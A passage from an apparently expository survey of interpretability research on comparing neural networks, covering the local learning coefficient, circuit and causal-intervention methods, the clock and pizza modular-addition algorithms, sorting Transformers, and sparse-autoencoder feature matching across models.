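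Flatness is informative only among models with similar losses. The final models are all trained solutions, but their losses differ, unlike those in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. The largest batches were 16 times the size of the smallest, so the models trained on them had processed 16 times as much text after the same number of updates. The models with wider basins had therefore seen less text and predicted it less well.

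The formula also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, but in the one-unit network the loss stays at zero along the curve $aw = 1$. One eigenvalue is then zero, so the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Measuring solutions with flat directions therefore requires more information than curvature provides.

### Defining the local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of the weights near a minimum whose loss is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the minimum's own loss. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero,

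$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\, \epsilon^{\lambda} \left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. The whole number $m$, the multiplicity, sets a more slowly varying correction, and $c$ is a constant. The definition covers only a small ball around the minimum, which keeps the volume finite. When $m = 1$, halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so specifying weights with half the error takes $\lambda$ extra bits.

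Three losses with a minimum at zero show how the shape of a loss affects which weights have a loss of at most $\epsilon$. For $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, these weights form a disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. For $w_1^2 w_2^2$, they form a cross along the two axes, and one can calculate its area within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. For $w^4$, they form an interval from $-\epsilon^{1/4}$ to $\epsilon^{1/4}$.

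| Loss | Volume within tolerance $\epsilon$ | Coefficient | Hessian at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | $\pi\epsilon$ | 1 | Both eigenvalues are 2 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^2$ | $4\sqrt{\epsilon} + 2\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\log(1/\epsilon)$ | 1/2, with multiplicity 2 | Zero |
| $w^4$ | $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | Zero |

The Hessian is zero for the last two losses and for a constant loss, so it cannot distinguish the three. The constant loss has a coefficient of 0. More generally, the Hessian shows how many directions have no curvature, but not whether the loss in those directions rises like $w^4$, like $w^6$ or not at all. Conversely, the coefficient is 1/2 for both $w^2$ and $100w^2$, although their curvatures differ by a factor of 100.

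If the loss curves upwards in all $d$ directions, the coefficient is $d/2$, half the number of weights. A lower coefficient means that the solution is more degenerate, with more ways to change the weights without raising the loss much. Lau and colleagues call such solutions simpler. They prove that a smooth and invertible change of variables does not change the coefficient, so the objection about rescaling does not apply to it. In the one-unit network, the low-loss strip has a width proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ near both solutions, so both have a coefficient of 1/2 even though their traces are 4 and 200.

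The coefficient comes from Watanabe's singular learning theory, which studies statistical models with such degenerate solutions. In Bayesian learning, the preferred region after $n$ examples is roughly the one with the lowest value of $nL + \lambda \log n$, where $L$ is the loss and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and solution B has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 50. The theory predicts a preference for A until there are about 43,000 examples, and for B after that. Researchers don't yet know whether ordinary training follows the same pattern.

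### Estimating the coefficient

The volume in a space of millions of dimensions is too hard to compute directly. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights $w$ near the solution with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n},$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples and $\gamma$ controls how closely the samples stay to $w^*$. The estimate is the average rise in loss, multiplied by $n\beta$:

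$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

The samples come from gradient steps on small batches, with added random noise and a pull back towards $w^*$. In a degenerate landscape, this random walk easily reaches other weights with a low loss, so the average rise in loss is small. Without the pull, the formula gives exactly 1/2 for the loss $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on networks without nonlinearities, with up to 100 million parameters, for which the true values are known from theory. They also compared image networks trained with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (reuse of the previous step's direction) led to lower coefficients and better test accuracy, even though most of the training losses were close to zero. This is direct evidence, though only from image networks, that the coefficient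 can separate trained models with similar losses. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also points out this use.

Nobody knows the true values for Transformers, so Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, trust only the ranking of their estimates. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that the random walk may need many passes through the data to settle, and proposes a different estimate of local volume that needs few samples.

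A further problem is that $w^*$ should be a minimum, while researchers often apply the estimator to models in the middle of training. The random walk may then find a lower loss than the one it started from, which can make the estimate negative. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, builds on a method by Imai that uses the variance of the loss along the walk:

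$$\hat\lambda = (n\beta)^2\, \mathrm{Var}[L_n(w)].$$

This also gives 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$, and it doesn't require knowing the loss at the minimum. But researchers usually compute the loss on small batches, so part of the variance comes from the choice of batch. Cai evaluates each set of weights on several fresh batches, measures the variance between batches for the same weights, and subtracts it.

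The correction changed the conclusion in five small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance after 40 passes through the data. From that point to the end of training, the uncorrected values fell, while the corrected ones reached a low in mid-training and then rose. Even the corrected value isn't purely a coefficient, because a loss that slopes without curving also produces variance along the walk. Cai did not test language models, so it isn't clear how much batch noise has affected results for them.

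### Developmental stages in a small Transformer

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer Transformer with about 3 million parameters. The model has attention layers only. They looked for plateaus, where the coefficient briefly stops changing, and used them to divide training into five stages. Then they checked what the model was learning in each one:

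1. It predicts each token from the one before it.
2. It learns common longer sequences of tokens.
3. Some attention heads begin to attend to the previous token.
4. Induction heads form, and the model makes better use of its context.
5. Training converges.

The researchers found the boundaries without looking at the model's heads or predictions, so the agreement is good evidence that the coefficient responds to changes in what the model computes. In a second Transformer, trained on a regression task, the coefficient showed clear boundaries that statistics of the Hessian did not. Other training seeds gave similar stages. However, the researchers used the coefficient to follow a model through training, not to tell finished models apart.

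Wang and colleagues refined the measure to study individual attention heads in the same model. They let the random walk change only the weights of one head. They can also compute the loss on a particular kind of text, such as computer code, to measure how much information the head's weights contain about the patterns in that text.

Heads that do similar work had similar coefficient curves over training. An algorithm that grouped the curves by shape recovered the types of head that the researchers had identified by other means. In the second layer, heads that had memorised many token sequences ended with higher coefficients than heads that carry out a simple procedure, such as matching brackets.

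Two induction heads had almost equal coefficients on general text, but on code one was clearly higher. This suggested that the head had specialised in patterns common in code. When the researchers switched off each head in turn, the tokens whose predictions worsened most without this one did tend to involve punctuation and special characters. Both heads were in one model. In principle the same measurement could compare heads from different models, but the method relies on the whole curve over training, so it would need checkpoints from both models.

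### Susceptibilities across four seeds

A coefficient gives one number for a head. Susceptibilities instead describe how a head affects the prediction of each token. Let $\Delta L$ be the rise in the average loss when one changes the weights of a component $C$ slightly, and let $\ell_{xy}$ be the loss on the token $y$ after the context $x$. The susceptibility is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\Delta L,\; \ell_{xy} - L\right],$$

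with the covariance taken over random changes to the weights. *Structural Inference* (2025) estimates it from sampled weights, as the average of the products minus the product of the averages. Suppose three changes to a head raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the extra loss on "cat" is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The covariance is about 0.013, so the susceptibility is −0.013. A negative value means that damage to the head tends to hurt this token more than most, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the head works against it.

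In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) calculated these values for the 3-million-parameter model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. The model has 16 heads, so each token in its context gets a list of 16 numbers. The researchers drew a map that places tokens with similar lists close together. Different kinds of token, such as word endings, numbers and repeated sequences, separated into different regions as training progressed. On the map, they also saw a separate group of spaces and line breaks, which led them to a previously unnoticed structure for counting such tokens.

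They repeated the analysis on three more seeds of this model. In all four, the same kinds of token tended to appear in the same parts of the map, and the maps developed in similar ways. This suggests that the seed has little effect on how the heads as a group divide up the work. According to Wang and colleagues, the earlier study also used susceptibilities to identify the induction heads in each of the four models. This matters for comparing seeds because Trott found that the location of a given kind of head varies considerably between them.

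The similarity of the maps is less specific than it looks. At the end of training, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variation in the susceptibilities. It separates tokens that nearly all heads support from tokens that nearly all heads suppress. Differences in which heads affect which tokens must therefore lie mostly in the remaining 5%. Because all four models learned from the same data, their similarity along the main direction could also reflect the text more than the models.

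*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the method beyond two-layer networks to Pythia-14M and finds groups of tokens that correspond to hundreds of patterns in language, mathematics and code. It reports that this structure persists in models of other sizes.

### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth loss curve

A smooth loss curve can hide abrupt learning if different abilities improve at different times. To find such changes, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss by individual token and by direction in the space of weights. For an example $x$ and a direction $b$, the part of the change in loss between two checkpoints that belongs to $b$ is roughly

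$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\; \langle b, \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t\rangle.$$

POLCA estimates how much movement along a direction $b$ changes the loss. It multiplies the slope of the loss along $b$ by the distance the weights moved along $b$, then adds a correction for curvature. If movement along one direction lowers the loss on a token by 0.30 and movement along another raises it by 0.28, the ordinary loss curve shows only a fall of 0.02.

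The method takes the Hessian's sharpest directions at successive checkpoints, each perpendicular to those already chosen. It removes directions along which the model does not improve overall. Then, for each remaining direction, it groups the tokens whose loss changes in a similar way over time.

The first test of POLCA used a Transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add two three-digit numbers. Grouping the tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, but not the cases that require carrying a 1. Carries made up 51.4% of the purest of these groups and 97.3% of POLCA's purest group. After the ordinary loss had levelled off, 35.5% of POLCA's groups still showed a sudden improvement, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

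Comparing the purest groups somewhat favours POLCA, because it forms separate groups for every direction and so has more chances to produce a pure one. But this can't explain the whole difference, because the second direction alone produced a group that was 90% carries.

In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 remaining directions had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along some directions, the loss rose on one group and fell on another, as it did with noun phrases that rename another noun and similar phrases in lists.

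Kangaslahti and colleagues follow breakroughs within each model's training but don't compare them across seeds or architectures. Separately trained models don't share directions in weight space, so a comparison could instead use which tokens fall into the same group and when their loss drops. The experiments used small models because the method needs frequent checkpoints and many Hessian calculations. A single sharp direction may also mix several abilities.

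## Comparing the algorithms that models implement

An algorithm computes an answer from an input through a series of intermediate results. To test whether a model uses one of these results, researchers change it inside the network and check whether the answer changes as it would if the model followed the algorithm. A probe can't replace this test because it can find an intermediate result that the model never uses. A loss barrier can separate two models, but it doesn't show what either one computes.

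### Interchange interventions

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) explains the method with the task of adding three numbers. Suppose we think that a network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. An interchange intervention tests this in four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as 4, 2 and 8. The partial sum should be 6 and the answer 14.
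2. Run it on a counterfactual input, also called the source, such as 2, 9 and 7. Save the activation that we think holds the partial sum, which should now be 11.
3. Run the base input again, but replace that activation with the saved one.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, which is 11 + 8 = 19.

An output of 14 would mean that the activation has no effect on the answer. An output of 18, the answer to the source, would mean that it carries the whole answer, not just the partial sum. Swaps can also distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers to ordinary sums. For example, if a network adds the last two numbers first, swapping its partial sum would give 4 + 16 = 20.

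Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. *PLOT* (2026) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of pairs on which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. Because a network may also spread the partial sum over many units, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) includes distributed interventions, which swap a quantity stored across several units.

According to *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), an algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network only relative to an alignment, which specifies where the network holds each of the algorithm's variables. The choice of alignment needs limits. In the example, swapping the first two input numbers themselves also gives 19 in any network that adds correctly, however it computes the sum. Sutter and colleagues showed more generally in 2025 that, under mild assumptions, almost any algorithm fits almost any network if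 the alignment can be any function.

Researchers need a simple alignment for each model and high accuracy in both to claim that two models run the same algorithm. That accuracy must hold on swaps where rival algorithms would produce different outputs. Similar interventions have helped researchers compare how architectures recall information from the context.

### Circuits

A circuit is the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads, and its edges are the direct paths from one component to another. A circuit is a small subset of these nodes and edges. To test it, researchers disable everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour survives:

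$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone and $\varnothing$ is the model with the circuit disabled. If $m$ is 5.0 for $G$, 4.2 for $C$ and 1.0 for $\varnothing$, the faithfulness is 3.2/4.0, or 0.8, about the level researchers usually require.

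A circuit shows which parts of a model are used for a task, but not what algorithm they implement. Two models can implement the same algorithm in different heads, and in principle their algorithms could differ even if they used the same heads.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small one-layer Transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and concluded that networks with perfect accuracy used different algorithms. Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers evenly around a circle. With 12 numbers, $n$ is at $30n$ degrees, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

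The clock algorithm adds the angles. The total is 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1. A network sees coordinates instead of angles, so it has to use identities such as

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b,$$

which require multiplying a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Attention can do this, because it multiplies relevance weights by the content at each position.

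The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle:

| Sum | Midpoint | Distance from centre | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 = 1 | (0.250, 0.067) | 0.26 | 15° |
| 0 + 1 = 1 | (0.933, 0.250) | 0.97 | 15° |
| 6 + 7 = 1 | (−0.933, −0.250) | 0.97 | 195° |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | (0, 0) | 0 | None |

All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on one line through the centre, and doubling either direction along this line gives 30°. The network can do the doubling without multiplying anything, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. For a midpoint $(x, y)$, it computes

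$$\alpha = |x| - |y|, \qquad \beta = \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

For 10 + 3, this gives (0.183, 0.095), a direction of about 27°. The nearest number is 1, at 30°. Absolute values are easy for a network to compute, since $|z| = \mathrm{relu}(z) + \mathrm{relu}(-z)$.

The pizza algorithm works poorly for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a circle of 12 numbers, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some are close to it. The networks use several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was above 90%.

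The two algorithms predict different scores for an answer $c$. If the numbers are spaced by an angle $w$, the scores are

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so a pizza network's confidence in its answer should be lower when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. In the network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

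They also compared how the output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. Changing either input has the same effect on a sum $x + y$, while the effect of changing $x$ in a product $xy$ depends on $y$. Their measure, gradient symmetricity, is 1 if the two responses always match. It was 0.99 for a network with constant attention, which mixes the two inputs in fixed proportions, and 0.33 for a network with ordinary attention.

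To test what determines which algorithm a network learns, "The Clock and the Pizza" trained networks with attention ranging from constant to ordinary. As attention came closer to ordinary, the networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at a point closer to ordinary attention. Many networks fitted neither description. Only about a third of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy arranged their numbers in circles.

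### One solution at another level of description

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm. They start from an earlier finding about the layer after attention, where the input to each neuron is roughly a sum of two waves, one for each number:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R).$$

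The shifts $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ differ from neuron to neuron. If the two shifts within each neuron are equal, the expression becomes

$$\cos\phi\,(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b) - \sin\phi\,(\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b).$$

Every neuron then depends only on the two sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza midpoint. Together, the neurons form a filled disc. If the shifts are independent, the neurons keep all four coordinates and form a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case produces the clock's circle.

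Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a clock and a pizza. In both, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation within a group of neurons that used the same circle, and the points formed a disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with ordinary attention and those with constant attention had almost the same distribution of shifts. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, without attention, formed a torus. Since the disc is a flattened torus, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard all these networks as versions of one solution.

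This is good evidence that the clock networks don't add angles as cleanly as the first study suggested. But networks with ordinary attention still differ from those with constant attention. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the two groups were only 0.03 apart in where their neurons responded most strongly, but 0.78 apart in gradient symmetricity. Gradient symmetricity separates the groups well, though it doesn't classify every network correctly. Some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contain a wave in $a + b$, as the clock requires. The analysis of the shifts assumes that neurons contain no such wave, so it can't show how much the wave matters.

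The verdict therefore depends on which property we compare:

| Level of description | Constant attention ("pizza") | Ordinary attention ("clock") |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | All correct | All correct |
| Activations after attention | Disc | Disc |
| Response to small changes in the two inputs | Nearly the same for both | Different |
| Accuracy with one circle left | Zero for some differences between the numbers | Does not depend on the difference |

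*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both more abstractly, as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from partial information. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 2 when divided by 4. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups narrow it down to one number.

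That description is correct for both networks, but we couldn't predict from it which sums fail when we remove all circles but one. We also need to know whether a network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, so that distinction still matters.

### Two ways to sort a list

With 59 numbers there are only 3,481 possible sums, so two networks that get all of them right can make different errors only if someone damages them. Sorting is a better test of whether the algorithm matters, because lists can always get longer. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer Transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. The runs differed only in their initial weights, and all reached perfect accuracy.

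When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some models still sorted every list and others sorted almost none. The researchers call the first kind single-stage and the second two-stage. On lists longer than those in training, the two-stage models remained almost perfect and the single-stage models failed.

The explanation is how close together the numbers are. Sixteen numbers between 1 and 128 are about eight apart on average, 64 numbers are two apart, and a list of all 128 has no gaps. To find the next number, a single-stage model attends to several candidates at once (3.6 on average at the training length), and the later layers seem to choose among them. This works when the candidates are far apart, but single-stage models can't sort even a short list of consecutive numbers. Such lists are so rare in training that they don't affect the measured accuracy, and researchers can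 use them to find the defect without testing long lists.

In most two-stage models, the first attention layer can handle neighbouring numbers alone, while the second handles larger gaps. To check this, Gatmiry and colleagues forced one layer at a time to attend to a number of their choice and recorded whether the model then output it. At large gaps, redirecting the second layer nearly always changed the output, while redirecting the first layer's direct path to the output had little effect. The first layer also seems to help the second by giving it an upper limit for the next number, which leaves fewer candidates. The evidence for this comes partly from simplified cases in which the first layer attends to a single number.

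Changing the relative scale of the two layers' initial weights also controlled which kind of model emerged. When the scales were equal, 26 of 100 models became two-stage. Raising the second layer's scale from 0.010 to 0.013 made all of them two-stage, and raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead left none two-stage. Most models produced this way handled longer lists as well or as badly as expected for their type.

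Using both layers isn't always better. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the single-stage models did better on long lists. The two-stage models failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. To predict how a model will do on longer inputs, we have to know which inputs its algorithm handles badly and whether they become more common with length. Researchers have also found several mechanisms among models trained to track a changing state.

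### Comparing interpretations without writing them down

These studies took a lot of manual work, which is hard to repeat for every pair of models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models share an algorithm without anyone having to describe the algorithm. The paper treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

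To approximate this, they create variants of each model by changing components that don't affect the task. They then ask whether a model's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, using the error of the best linear map between them. If the models share an algorithm, neither should be consistently closer. The score, called congruity, is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|,$$

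where $n$ is the number of rounds, each with one comparison from either model's side, and $s$ counts the comparisons in which the model's own variant was closer. In 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. If the variant is closer in all of them, congruity is 0. If it is closer in 150, congruity is 0.5, and if it is closer in 100, congruity is 1.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting, and made 100 networks for each program. Congruity was high between networks that implement the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are.

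They then turned to language models and a task called indirect object identification, in which the model reads about one person giving something to another and must name the recipient. After "Anna and Tom were in the park, and Tom threw the ball to", it should write "Anna". Tigges and colleagues, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), had argued that circuits persist as models train and grow. According to Sun and Toneva, that work found that Pythia models of all sizes use the same circuit for this task, though larger models need more components for it, and that GPT-2 uses a different one. The congruity scores fit this finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

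If this holds more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a large one. But other differences between model families, such as their training data, could also make their representations less alike. Two pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high scores, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain. The test also requires knowing which components don't matter for the task, so researchers still have to find the circuit, though they don't have to interpret it.

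### Several circuits for one task

Rai and colleagues question whether a task has a single circuit even within one model. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or kind of content. For example, one variant of indirect object identification has three people instead of two. In GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they searched for a circuit on each variant, keeping the top 5% of edges, and tested whether it was as faithful on a related variant as that variant's own circuit.

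Of 136 pairs of variants, both circuits transferred in 43, only one transferred in 86, and neither did in 7. A circuit could lose much of its faithfulness on another variant. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and must name the object in a given box. Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

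The 7 pairs with no transfer in either direction are the best evidence for different mechanisms, because a one-way transfer may only mean that the harder variant needs everything the easier one needs, plus something more. Rai and colleagues counted any loss larger than the sampling noise as a failure, so some of the 86 failures may be small losses.

A circuit can have high faithfulness even when it contains more than one mechanism. In Llama, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. When the researchers mixed the two datasets and searched for one circuit, it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Nearly all its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits, so the search had merged two mechanisms.

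These results don't contradict the persistence that Tigges and colleagues report, because many models can share one circuit for one kind of sentence and use a different circuit for another kind. In GPT-2 Small, none of the seven pairs of variants of indirect object identification transferred in both directions. Researchers who use different sentences to find two models' circuits may therefore mistake a difference between the sentences for a difference between the models.

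Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by which edges matter for each, then searching for a circuit in each group. This largely separated the variants in all 7 pairs that showed no transfer. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

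## Comparing models feature by feature

Researchers have to choose a task before they can find a circuit, so comparing circuits can't reveal a difference that nobody thought to look for. They can instead split each model's activations into thousands of features and check which features both models have. A feature here is a direction in activation space that responds to one recognisable property of the input, such as the name of a country.

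### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are poor units for this comparison because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. Only a few properties are present at any one token, so the directions that represent them can overlap with little interference.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to separate these directions. For an activation vector $h$, it computes

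$$f_i = \mathrm{relu}(w_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active and $d_i$ is the feature's direction. The set of all directions is the dictionary, which usually has many times more entries than $h$ has dimensions. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which keeps most features at zero. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the activation is $(3,4)$. The first two directions can reconstruct it with strengths 3 and 4, at a penalty of $7\alpha$. The third can reconstruct it alone with strength 5, at a penalty of $5\alpha$, so training favours the single feature. Researchers usually fix the length of the directions, since training could otherwise lower the penalty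 by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features.

The autoencoder doesn't label its features, so researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages where it is most active, or by having a language model read them and write an explanation.

### Matching features between a Transformer and Mamba

Two models have different activation spaces, so we can't compare the directions of their features. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared when the features are active. They used Pythia-160M, a Transformer, and a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, which had learned from the same text with the same tokeniser. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. Then they ran both models on a million tokens of web text and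 found, for each Pythia feature, the highest correlation with any Mamba feature:

$$\rho_i = \max_j\, \mathrm{corr}\big(f_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, f_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big).$$

If two features are each active on 1,000 of the million tokens, always with the same strength, and share 500 of those tokens, their correlation is about 0.5.

For comparison, they also matched Pythia with a copy trained from another seed, and matched two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model:

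| Comparison | What differs | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One Pythia model, two sets of autoencoders | Autoencoder training | 0.81 |
| Two Pythia models | Also the model's seed | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | Also the architecture | 0.74 |

More than 30% of Pythia's features had a counterpart in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but matching individual neurons instead of features showed almost no similarity between the two models. A feature in layer $l$ of Pythia usually had its match near layer $2l$ of Mamba, at the same relative depth. Feature similarity was almost as high for RWKV, a recurrent model of similar size.

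Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02, whereas even within a single model the average was 0.19 short of a perfect score. The architecture's effect may be somewhat larger, because each Pythia feature could be matched against 24 dictionaries from Mamba but only 12 from the other Pythia model. Both models were also trained on the same text, so the result is little evidence about whether models trained on different data converge.

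The features that match best are the least interesting. Wang and colleagues found that features with correlations near 1 mostly respond to a single token, such as an opening bracket. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and those below about 0.2 mostly had no discernible meaning. Any model that receives a token, perhaps even an untrained model, could have a feature for it, but the paper reports no comparison with untrained models.

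Models with similar features can still move information differently. Wang and colleagues examined how Mamba continues repeated sequences, for example by predicting "B" after "A B ... A". In a Transformer, one attention head records at B that A came before it, and an induction head at the second A finds this record. Mamba combines A and B in a similar way, but writes the pair into its state at the token after B. A short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, makes this possible.

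The researchers confirmed the position by replacing the input to the state in layer 17 with the input from a sequence containing a different B. Replacing it at B hardly changed the score for the correct answer, but replacing it one token later lowered the score by 9 to 17 points. They saw the same shift in indirect object identification, and don't know why Mamba does this, since it could write B into the state immediately. Such shifts could also be a problem for matching by correlation, because two features that carry the same information one token apart would look unrelated.

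### Features that depend on the autoencoder's seed

The 0.81 in the table doesn't show how much an autoencoder's features depend on the model and how much on the autoencoder's own training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. Because these autoencoders share an activation space, they could match features by direction. They paired the features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

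Two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M from different random seeds, shared only 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. With nine seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of one autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear meanings, so we can't dismiss them all as noise. Longer training increased the overlap, and using autoencoders with more features reduced it.

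The two studies measured different things, which may explain why these numbers look much worse than a correlation of 0.81. Two features can be highly correlated without having similar directions. Wang and colleagues also used a sparsity penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found to give more stable features than TopK, and they searched every layer for the best match.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial explanation. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones) and more often responded to fragments of words. Removing them damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four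 times as many unstable features to make up for their lower frequency.

Although the individual unstable features didn't recur, the subspace they covered did. This can happen because different sets of directions can span the same subspace. Suppose the activations fill a plane evenly. One run could learn directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another could learn directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reconstruct every point in the plane, but the closest directions from the two sets have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so by the usual threshold the runs share no features.

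As a remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several seeds, removed near-duplicates, and used those that recurred most often to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, the new autoencoder reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Other groups have tried tying features to examples in the data, imposing an order on the features, or training on text the model has written. A simpler precaution when comparing two models is to train several autoencoders on each and consider only the features that recur across that model's autoencoders.

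### A claim of 99.98% alignment

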